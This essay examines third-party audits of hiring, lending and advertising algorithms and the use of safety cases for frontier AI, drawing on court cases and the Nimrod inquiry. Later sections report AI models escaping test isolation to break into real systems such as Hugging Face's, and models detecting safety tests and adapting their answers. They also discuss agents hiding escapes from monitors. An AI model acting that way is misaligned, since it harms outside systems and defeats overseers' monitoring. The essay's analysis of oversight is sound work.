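Suppose Calder's impact assessment rated the risk of bias as low on the developer's word. The worker's lawyers could compare that rating with last year's pass rates. If an earlier draft had rated the risk as high and an executive had changed the rating without new evidence, the assessment would hurt Calder more than having no assessment. A better assessment would record the 15-point gap, the questionnaire section that Calder removed because of it, and the name of the manager who accepted the remaining gap. A judge might still disagree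 with that manager, but could see what the manager knew and why Calder went ahead.

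## Third-party audits as evidence

Calder Freight wrote its own impact assessment, so the worker's lawyers will point out that it was judging itself. Calder could answer by paying an outsider to examine the tool. What the outsider's report would prove depends partly on the kind of conclusion it contains:

| Conclusion | Example for Calder | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A measured fact | The tool passed 50% of men and 35% of women last year | Whether the gap is lawful |
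| Conformity with a standard | Calder's risk programme meets ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether the standard is demanding enough, and whether the tool works |
| An opinion on the whole process | Calder selects supervisors soundly | Whether another auditor would agree |

A second expert with the same data can repeat an auditor's measurement in an afternoon. The auditor's opinion would help Calder most, but a judge cannot easily check it because it rests on the auditor's own judgment about what matters.

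The weight of an audit also depends on how the auditor worked. An auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. An auditor who read only the documents the developer chose cannot say how the tool treats real applicants. Testing the January version does not show how the June version performs. If the auditor set the criteria after seeing the results, almost any tool could pass.

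The worker's lawyers must also be able to question the auditor. In a US federal court, an audit report offered as proof of its own conclusions is hearsay, and one that Calder commissions for the lawsuit will not normally qualify as a business record. Calder would have to call the auditor as an expert witness, and the worker's lawyers could then cross-examine the auditor about the data left out of the audit. Privilege may keep an audit out of the case, as it did with Workday's bias tests. An audit that nobody can read carries little weight, as VU Amsterdam found when it relied on an unpublished study of Proctorio.

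### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The required audits measure only impact ratios. According to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), the auditor calculates a ratio for each sex and racial group by comparing that group with the most successful one, as the four-fifths rule does.

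If a tool gives scores, New York City's rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. Suppose Calder hired there, and 56% of its male applicants and 41% of its female applicants scored above the median. The published ratio would be 0.73. If Calder then raised its pass mark to 80, which 10% of men and 5% of women reach, the ratio of pass rates would be 0.50, but an audit of the same scores would still report 0.73.

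The ordinance sets no minimum ratio. An employer with a ratio of 0.30 can publish it and keep using the tool, although publishing it would give a Title VII claimant the first part of her case. The auditor does not have to check whether the scores predict performance, or test for disparities by age or disability. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules also leave much of the method to the auditor, including how to access the algorithm and interpret the evidence.

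For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13. This does not prove that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does so. An applicant therefore cannot tell whether an employer that posts nothing is violating the law or is not covered by it.

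Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. Calder, with a ratio of 0.73, would be tempted to conclude that its recruiters make the decisions and that the ordinance does not apply. The published audits are weak evidence about hiring tools in general, because the employers with the worst ratios have the most reason not to publish.

The city was not catching many of these employers. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed two years of enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews. The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff found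 17 potential cases among the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), which also counts 13 recommendations. Nobody has ruled on the 17, but the size of the difference suggests that the department's reviews were of little use. The city has promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

### HireVue's commissioned audit

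An employer that wants a broader endorsement can commission one. HireVue sells software that scores job candidates on recorded interviews and games. HireVue (2021) announced on 12 January that an outside audit had found that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The auditor was O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), led by Cathy O'Neil, who wrote a well-known book on harmful algorithms.

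The sentence does come from the audit, but ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) also describes the audit's limits. ORCAA examined ready-made assessments for people early in their careers, and left out the custom assessments that HireVue builds around a client's own measures of job performance. It wrote that this "was not a comprehensive audit" and that the case it had examined was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business, whereas HireVue's announcement called it "a representative use case". However, ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to pick a difficult case, so the choice did not obviously favor the company.

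ORCAA found that the software predicted the scores that trained human reviewers or psychometric tests would have given, but it did not examine whether candidates with high scores did the job better. This gap in the evidence of validity is the audit's most important limit for a court, and it means an employer could not satisfy *Albemarle* with this audit.

ORCAA worked mainly through documents and interviews, including interviews with groups that represent minority and neuro-atypical candidates. It found that HireVue set aside about 5% of videos for human scoring because they contained too little material, and did so at different rates for different ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates more often gave very short answers such as "I don't know". HireVue responded by letting the algorithm score these answers, which closed the gap in referrals to human scorers but does not establish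 that the candidates got fairer scores. ORCAA also relied on HireVue's statement that it was carrying out the other fixes.

The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) asked whether such audits reduce algorithmic bias or are simply good publicity. A judge can avoid the question by reading the full report instead of the press release. ORCAA regarded the voluntary audit as evidence that HireVue cares about fairness. That is plausible, but Duke Power's good intentions did not make its tests job-related.

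### Upstart's monitor

The online lender Upstart agreed to a much closer examination. Its model considered applicants' education. In 2020 a campaign group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, reported that a hypothetical graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would pay about $3,500 more for a loan than an otherwise identical graduate of New York University. Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, then appointed the law firm Relman Colfax to test the model and recommend changes. Statisticians from two other firms, Sentrana and BLDS, worked with Relman Colfax.

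The monitor published four reports between 2021 and March 2024. Relman Colfax (2024) found no quantitative evidence that Upstart's variables acted as close proxies for race or other protected characteristics. But it found that the model approved Black applicants less often, and it identified what it believed "would likely have been a viable alternative model" with smaller disparities. The monitor found no pricing disparities, according to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024).

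Upstart updated its live model before the monitor, Relman Colfax, had finished analysing the previous version. In its third report, in September 2022, the firm therefore could not recommend the specific alternative it had found. It recommended instead that Upstart apply the same method to its current and future models.

Upstart accepted nearly all of the advice from its monitor, Relman Colfax, but disagreed with it about how to decide whether an alternative model performs as well as the existing one. Upstart said the monitor's alternative would reduce accuracy. Relman Colfax replied that nobody can know exactly how any model will perform, so the comparison has to allow for a range. American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* (2024) quotes the monitor as calling the issue "critical" and criticising the assumption that an alternative must exactly equal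 the existing model on a chosen measure.

Suppose Upstart's model had an AUC between 0.730 and 0.745 over the past eight quarters, averaging 0.738, and the alternative model would have averaged 0.735. The monitor can argue that Upstart's AUC already varies by more than the 0.003 difference. Upstart can answer that the variation affects both models, so it would lose the 0.003 every quarter. Both calculations are correct, but there was no legal standard for how much accuracy a lender must give up. Upstart proposed its own alternative, but the monitor had not validated it when the monitorship ended.

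No court has considered the reports. They would still be good evidence, because Upstart's critics had agreed to the monitor's appointment and the monitor tested the actual model over several years. It also published findings that favoured each side. A lender's lawyer could point out that BLDS sells this kind of analysis, and so benefits when lenders search for alternatives. The larger weakness is that the monitor could only make recommendations, which Upstart could refuse without penalty. Since the CFPB removed the effects test in July 2026, a lender in Upstart's position has even less reason to accept them.

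### Limits on Meta's housing advertisements

When the Justice Department settled with Meta in June 2022, it avoided an impasse like Upstart's by negotiating the numbers. The department had alleged that Meta's algorithms showed housing advertisements to a different mix of people than advertisers had chosen. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System. According to the department, the system narrows differences in sex and estimated race or ethnicity between the eligible audience and the people who actually see an advertisement. A court approved the settlement without deciding whether Meta had broken the law.

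If 50% of the eligible audience are women but only 42% of the people who see the advertisement are, the variance for sex is 8%. For race, with several groups, it is in effect the smallest share of viewers one would have to replace to make the two audiences match. In January 2023 the parties agreed what share of advertisements had to stay within a variance of 10%, and what share within 5%. The targets rose in stages, and the consultancy Guidehouse checked each of Meta's reports. Its results for estimated race and ethnicity, from the first stage through the second to the third, were:

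| Stage | Variance of 10% or less: required | Achieved | Variance of 5% or less: required | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 69.7% | 75.6% | 48.5% | 52.1% |
| Second | 74.0% | 80.1% | 52.6% | 57.6% |
| Third | 80.1% | 81.3% | 56.8% | 58.8% |

Meta exceeded its targets by a wider margin for sex. It kept 87.6% of advertisements within 10% in the first stage, against a target of 80.6%, and 93.5% in the second, against a target of 84.8%.

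The agreed limits let Guidehouse reach a definite answer, which Upstart's monitor could not do. But the limits were a compromise between the parties and do not define lawful treatment. Even at the third stage, nearly a fifth of the advertisements had a racial variance above 10%, which the settlement allowed.

Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's to a tenth of a percentage point every time, which is unsurprising because it ran the same calculation on data that Meta supplied. Detailed records of individual deliveries were not available, so in later rounds Guidehouse added artificial data representing ten days of advertising. Its work is strong evidence that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, weaker evidence that the data were complete, and no evidence about other kinds of advertisement. The Netherlands Institute's finding in February 2025 that Meta's delivery of job advertisements discriminated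 by gender is compatible with Guidehouse's five earlier verifications of Meta's compliance.

The fifth report, covering May to August 2024, came out that October, and Guidehouse updated it in December, according to the Justice Department's page on the case. The settlement provided for court oversight until 27 June 2026, so Meta's duty to meet the limits has presumably ended unless the parties extended it.

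### Audits in court

None of the best-known rulings on algorithms, including those on Houston's teacher evaluations and Tennessee's Medicaid system, TennCare, relied on an outside audit to find that an organisation had taken due care. Many disputes end without a published ruling, so a less prominent case may exist. The audits that TennCare reported to the federal government did not outweigh the evidence of defects in its system. The Apple Card investigation comes closest to an example, but the regulator's own staff examined the decisions.

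Courts have much more experience with financial audits than with algorithm audits. Under US securities law, investors who lose money on a misleading offering can sue the banks that sold it. If an outside accountant certified the misleading figures, a bank can defend itself by showing that it had no reasonable ground to believe they were false, without having investigated them itself. This gives a financial audit more legal force than any algorithm audit has.

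But this protection has limits. Arthur Andersen certified the accounts of WorldCom, a telecoms company that had hidden billions of dollars in costs. In 2004 Judge Denise Cote refused to clear the banks that had sold WorldCom's bonds. WorldCom had reported spending a smaller share of its revenue on other companies' phone lines than its rivals AT&T and Sprint did, and Cote held that a jury could see this as a red flag that should have made the banks ask questions. The banks settled before trial. By the same reasoning, a clean audit would not protect Calder if its own records showed a 15-point gap that the auditor had missed.

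Financial auditors also work under rules that algorithm auditors lack. They apply published accounting and auditing standards, and investors can sometimes sue them over a false certificate. A rejected applicant would struggle to sue Calder's auditor because she never relied on the audit. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, bringing down its auditor, Arthur Andersen, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed companies and can fine or bar them.

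Even with these arrangements, some financial audits are unreliable. The board's staff found that 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion. The board deliberately picks some riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. The figure is known only because the board inspects auditors, and nobody publishes an equivalent for audits of hiring tools.

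### Auditing the developers of frontier AI

Several proposals would bring similar scrutiny to the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier AI. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | Rough cost | What could still escape notice |
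|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, queried from outside, and a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Safety documents, decision records, samples of logs, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment |
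| 3, high | Several years | All models, including their internal workings, and any process | Several million dollars a year | Sophisticated deception; collusion |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Everything, with unannounced inspections and records that reveal tampering | Several million dollars a year | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

They regarded the first level as the best current practice in January 2026 and wanted the leading developers to reach the second soon. They thought the third might be feasible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if investment began promptly. They called their cost estimates very uncertain.

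A stated level would tell a judge much of what HireVue's press release left out. A judge who reads "no evidence of danger after three weeks of outside testing" can ask what a longer test would find. Brundage and colleagues also want a certificate to lapse when the model or its safeguards change materially. Under that rule, no one could have relied on a test of a model that Upstart had already replaced. If a company refuses access without good reason, they want the auditor to draw an adverse conclusion, much as a European court may count an employer's silence against it.

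Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires frontier-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the auditor must assess whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, examine its internal controls and identify material deviations. Within 30 days, the developer must send the report to the state emergency agency and the attorney general, and publish a summary and a redacted version. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), the auditor may have no other financial interest in the developer, and its pay may not depend on the result.

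These reports are likely to appear in lawsuits. Cooley warns that they could become "roadmaps for regulators" and advises developers to consider how legal privilege applies. A developer will struggle to keep a report confidential the way Workday kept its tests, because it must give the full version to the attorney general. But it could still run privileged tests first, and fixing any problems they reveal would make its models safer.

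California chose to encourage audits without requiring them. Under SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, a state agency must set out by 2028 how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). An earlier version of the bill would have given certified developers a defence against some injury claims, but the enacted version leaves the judge or jury to weigh the audit, as Hand did with the customs of tug owners. A companion law, AB 1405, bars anyone not on a state register from conducting AI audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

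Not all AI developers oppose mandatory outside reviews. In September, OpenAI endorsed a plan to require them, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

The strongest objection is that auditors do not yet know how to measure what the laws require them to assess. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) supports outside assessment in principle, but says that it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are also changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but Brundage and colleagues write that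 no sufficiently detailed criteria for frontier AI have won general acceptance. An early audit may therefore show that a developer followed its own safety plan, but not whether the plan was any good.

There are also few people to do the work. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. Rapid growth could lower the quality of the work, and conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in a small field because many of the experts own shares in the companies they would examine. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs.

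The conflict of interest created by payment is harder to fix. Philanthropists and the developers themselves fund most of today's assessments, and an assessor who embarrasses a developer may lose access to its next model. Illinois and California both adopted a rule that fees cannot depend on the result, but assessors can still hope to be hired again. Insurers could pay instead, or a regulator could pay from a levy on the industry. Brundage and colleagues recommend none of these yet, because there is little evidence of how well they work.

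The best evidence on third-party audits comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which some factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had a second team re-measure some of the results. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers changed the payment, assignment and checking together, the experiment does not show how much payment alone mattered. The second team could also return to the same chimney, whereas repeating an audit of an AI model would require the developer to keep the exact version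 that the first auditor tested.

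## What the case record implies for AI safety cases

An auditor examining an AI developer needs a definite statement of why the developer thinks its system is safe enough. British engineers have written such statements, called safety cases, for nuclear plants since 1965, and later began writing them for oil platforms, railways and military aircraft. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Several leading AI developers have adopted the idea. No court has judged a safety case for an AI system, so the rulings on hiring tests, benefits formulas and facial recognition are the nearest guide to how a judge would read one.

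### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case breaks a claim about the whole system into smaller claims that evidence can support, with an argument for why each piece of evidence supports its claim.

Suppose Larkfield, a fictional developer, has built an agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself) to find security flaws in software. Larkfield wants to test the agent on copies of companies' computer systems inside a sealed network. Its main claim is that these tests pose an acceptably low risk to anyone outside the network.

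| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot reach outside systems | The test network has no connection to the internet | A review of the network's settings |
| If it got out, staff would stop it before it did harm | A monitor reads everything the agent does and alerts staff, who can shut it down | The monitor caught 95 of 100 staged escapes, and staff shut the agent down within a minute in a drill |
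| It is unlikely to try | It obeys instructions to stay inside, and will do so in the real tests as well | No attempts in 3,000 practice tasks |

Without the second column, a reader might accept the 3,000 practice tasks as proof that the agent will behave. The argument shows that this conclusion assumes the agent will treat the real tests like the practice ones. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published template for AI safety cases because it leaves out this step and rests a claim about cyberattacks directly on evidence.

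Their larger complaint is that many proposed AI safety cases argue mainly that testers found nothing wrong with the finished model. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests confirm those decisions. A traditional safety case also covers the period after launch. The Health Foundation, a British charity, lists a process for monitoring whether the safety controls still work among a safety case's core contents.

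### What is reasonably practicable

British safety law usually requires people to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable, not to remove it entirely. The Court of Appeal explained the phrase in *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), where a miner's widow sued after part of the side of an underground roadway fell on him and killed him. Lord Justice Asquith wrote that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may omit a precaution only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The owner has to make this calculation before the accident. The Board lost because it failed to justify leaving the roadway as it was.

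Parliament put a similar burden on criminal defendants in section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, which requires the accused to prove that it was "not reasonably practicable to do more than was in fact done". The prosecution still has to prove that the accused exposed somebody to a risk. In 1975 an MP asked the government to move the burden back to the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused, saying that defendants would already have considered what was practicable as part of their duty (Hansard, 1975). The Court of Appeal upheld the burden in 2002, in a ruling that CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden* describes as apparently settling a conflict between lower courts.

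Under Walker's reasoning, a safety case matters in law because it can serve as the employer's own record that it weighed the risks in advance.

There appears to be no published prosecution of an AI developer under the Act, which protects people from injury and illness, not from lost data or money. But Larkfield could apply the same calculation to financial losses. Suppose removing the last physical link between its test network and the outside world would cost $2 million, and an escape would cost other companies $50 million. If the chance of an escape is 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is $50,000. The precaution costs 40 times as much, so Larkfield can argue that the cost is grossly disproportionate. If the chance is 1 in 20, the expected harm is $2.5 million and Larkfield has to pay for the precaution. Whether it has to pay therefore depends on a probability that it cannot reliably estimate.

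### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. According to *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team produced the aircraft's safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the government-commissioned review, concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. His review was an independent inquiry, not a court proceeding.

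The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the Nimrod review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they set out to document that belief instead of looking for reasons to doubt it.

In a speech to engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017), by then a judge, recalled that the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case had not properly dealt with 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The engineers and crews who worked with the Nimrod had no part in writing the safety case, and few knew it existed. The ministry signed it off during a slide presentation.

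Thirty years of flying was real evidence, but engineers had modified the aircraft over the decades and the RAF flew it harder from the late 1990s, so the evidence came partly from a different use. People had also come to regard the fuel leaks of the 1970s and 1980s as normal because none had caused a disaster.

Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that authors would think about managing danger instead of assuming safety. He also endorsed advice from two York University engineers to argue that the risks are under control, not that the system is safe. Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry considered risk cases and rejected them. But the lesson of the Nimrod has become part of British practice. The nuclear regulator, ONR, has guidance for its inspectors with an appendix on the failures Haddon-Cave found.

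### What AI developers publish in late 2026

OpenAI came closest to endorsing full safety cases in September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for success at tasks). The paper called a true safety case an "aspirational north star", because new abilities emerge in ways that make AI harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. A claimant could quote this against any developer that presents its safety case as equivalent to an aviation one.

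In November, OpenAI described its controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. It reviews a model before staff may use it and again before release. These commitments would be more useful to a court than a general promise of care, because an investigator can check whether a particular job stopped within 35 seconds.

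Anthropic publishes risk reports. In a pilot report in October 2025, it concluded that there was a very low but not completely negligible risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would act against its users or developers in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion, though not with every step of the reasoning. The review is better evidence than a bare endorsement because readers can see which steps an outsider disputed. But Anthropic still decides what outsiders may examine, and Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether its approach will produce meaningful oversight.

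In November OpenAI let four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, begin assessments on its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

Legislators have so far required developers to disclose their safety work instead of proving that their models are safe:

| Rule | Status | What a large developer must produce | Outside check |
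|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A published framework for managing catastrophic risk, a report on each new model, and reports of serious incidents to the state | No audit, but the developer must say how far outside evaluators took part |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | A similar framework, and notice of safety incidents within 72 hours | A new state office, but no audit |
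| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to meet binding duties in the AI Act | A framework, and a report on each model that justifies accepting its remaining risks | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the news site TensorFeed. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law leaves developers to design their own precautions and lets the government check their claims. The law also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives published safety claims some legal force but also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep them vague.

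The European code comes closest to requiring a safety case. A developer that signs it has to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, how much margin for error remains, and under what foreseeable conditions the justification would no longer hold. Under that rule, Larkfield would have to state that its argument fails if the test network is connected to the internet.

None of these laws places a burden on the developer like the one in section 40. They can also fail to cover the stage at which Larkfield's tests take place. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for the California and European rules, covers models it has released and, for some risks, models that staff use internally.

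### Models that reached real systems

In 2026 an assumption like Larkfield's first claim proved false at more than one company. During internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research systems. Without being told to, they also broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

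Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models entered real outside systems. According to its September assessment, testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models discounted signs that their surroundings were real. Meta also confirmed that one of its models had entered a real company's systems during a test.

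These are the developers' own accounts, although METR also investigated the Hugging Face incident. No court has ruled on any of them. In November, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #86*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that AI companies were facing lawsuits over loss of control. The claims in those lawsuits are still allegations.

The incidents damage a safety case differently from an ordinary error in a test result. Larkfield's argument would be slightly weaker if its monitor had caught 93 staged escapes instead of 95. But if the network is connected to the internet, the first claim is false. The third claim is also weaker, because an agent told that its targets were copies and instructed to attack them would attack real ones without disobeying. Larkfield's practice tasks would not have counted that as an escape attempt.

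### The judges' questions put to Larkfield

**Population and use.** In *Albemarle* and *Ewert*, the evidence failed because it came from people or jobs unlike those in dispute. For Larkfield, the equivalent of the population is the range of tasks it will give the agent. If each practice task took ten minutes and each real test will last three days, the agent will meet obstacles and opportunities that never arose in practice. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for very long tasks behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing tests had missed, and adds that test conditions will never perfectly match actual use.

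In *Bridges*, the police lost partly because they had relied on the software maker's assurances. Larkfield's staff both built the test network and reviewed its settings, so a judge would ask why nobody else had tried to find a way out of it. An outsider who only confirmed that a review took place would add little. Haddon-Cave complained that auditors of military safety cases looked at process rather than substance, and quoted an earlier rail inquiry's concern that auditors tended to "chase paper trails".

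The Nimrod's safety case was bad even though an independent adviser was involved, so a judge should ask what the outside reviewer did. Ten days spent trying to break out of the network would be stronger evidence than a signature on the safety case.

Courts in Tennessee and inquiries such as the one into Robodebt examined the gap between a warning and the response. OpenAI's record on its long-running model is fairly good evidence of care in responding to warnings. The company limited the model to monitored internal use, paused access when problems appeared, built new tests from the failures, and then restored limited access. It checked the new safeguards by replaying a small set of past cases. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, and the company judged what they missed to be of low severity.

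That check has the same limits as a validation study run on familiar data. OpenAI chose the cases and graded the results, and safeguards designed around old failures tend to do well when tested on them. The company acknowledged that the replays might not reproduce the original behaviour.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and tightened its isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident. A claimant would probably ask whether the earlier model's persistence in getting around restrictions had given OpenAI earlier reason to doubt those controls. The answer would depend on who knew what and when.

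Houston's school district could not defend teacher ratings that nobody outside the software company could recompute. Larkfield could let outsiders check its evidence without publishing anything dangerous. An outside assessor could rerun a random sample of the practice tasks on the same version of the agent, attack the network and read the monitor's logs. If Larkfield refuses, a judge who knows the Proctorio dispute will give the company's summary little weight.

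### What 3,000 trials without a failure prove

The comparison with the court cases becomes weaker when the harm is rare. Calder Freight's 15-point gap is visible in last year's figures because thousands of people applied. Larkfield has no failures to count and hopes to avoid them entirely.

Suppose the agent tries to escape in a fraction p of tasks, and each task is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no attempts in n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest value of p that is still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% level, is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

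(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 3,000 tasks, p could be as high as 0.1%. If customers then used the agent a million times, there could be 1,000 attempts.

| Independent trials without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

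The table gives only the rates that the trials cannot rule out, and the true rate may be far lower, or zero. An error rate of 0.1% would be excellent for a hiring tool, but 1,000 attempts by an agent that can break into hospital computers might be intolerable even if most failed.

A rich developer could run three million trials. If each takes eight hours, 10,000 copies of the agent running in parallel would finish in 100 days. Making the trials independent is harder. If the 3,000 tasks were really 100 scenarios, each reworded 30 times, and the agent behaves the same way regardless of wording, Larkfield has only about 100 independent trials. The highest rate compatible with its results is then about 3%, or 30,000 attempts in a million uses.

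Aircraft makers have the same statistical problem. Regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's system to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and showing this directly by testing would take about three billion hours, or more than 340,000 years of flying. Engineers instead use backups that fail independently and calculate the system's failure rate from data on individual parts. If each of two pumps fails once in 10,000 flights for unrelated reasons, both fail on the same flight about once in 100 million.

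Larkfield can try this multiplication with its second and third claims. If the agent attempts to escape in at most 0.1% of uses and the monitor misses 5% of attempts, at most 0.005% of uses, or 50 in a million, would lead to an unnoticed escape. But the multiplication is valid only if the monitor catches real escapes as reliably as staged ones. Unlike a pump, an agent capable enough to escape may also be capable enough to hide the escape from the monitor, which would make it a common cause that defeats both safeguards. If it evades the monitor every time, the limit rises to 1,000 in a million.

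Developers also have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate their frequency. An engineer can look up how often a type of valve has stuck, and Idaho could have looked up how often its budgets were too low. Feakins and colleagues point out that if even a negligible chance of human extinction counts as infinitely severe, the usual method of multiplying probability by severity stops giving useful answers. They suggest using the test of what is reasonably practicable instead. That test helps a developer choose between precautions, but the developer still needs some idea of the probability before it can call a precaution grossly disproportionate.

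### Systems that behave differently when tested

A hiring tool gives the same CV the same score whether or not an auditor is watching, but advanced models may behave differently when they are being tested. OpenAI says that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to a report by The Decoder listed in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*. If Larkfield's agent had recognised 2,700 of the 3,000 practice tasks as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 300 would provide evidence about real use, and the highest failure rate compatible with the results would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

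Courts have dealt with a product that behaved differently when tested. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and reduce their pollution only while it lasted. In 2014 American researchers measured emissions from cars on ordinary roads, where some emitted many times the legal limit. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017. The laboratory results were accurate, but they were poor evidence of how the cars performed in ordinary use.

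The road test worked because exhaust fumes are easy to measure and a car cannot detect a device clipped to its tailpipe. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is to monitor its actual use, starting with a few users and low stakes, which is roughly what OpenAI did with its long-running model. This catches common misbehaviour well, but it is much less useful for something the model would do only once, when the stakes were high and it predicted that it would succeed.

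### Whether a safety case can carry the weight

Feakins and colleagues think safety cases can help a great deal if developers adopt the whole discipline, from choosing training data to retiring the model. The process makes staff consider risks systematically and leaves a record of what they did at each stage. Haddon-Cave, who saw the harm a bad safety case could do, still called safety cases "invaluable".

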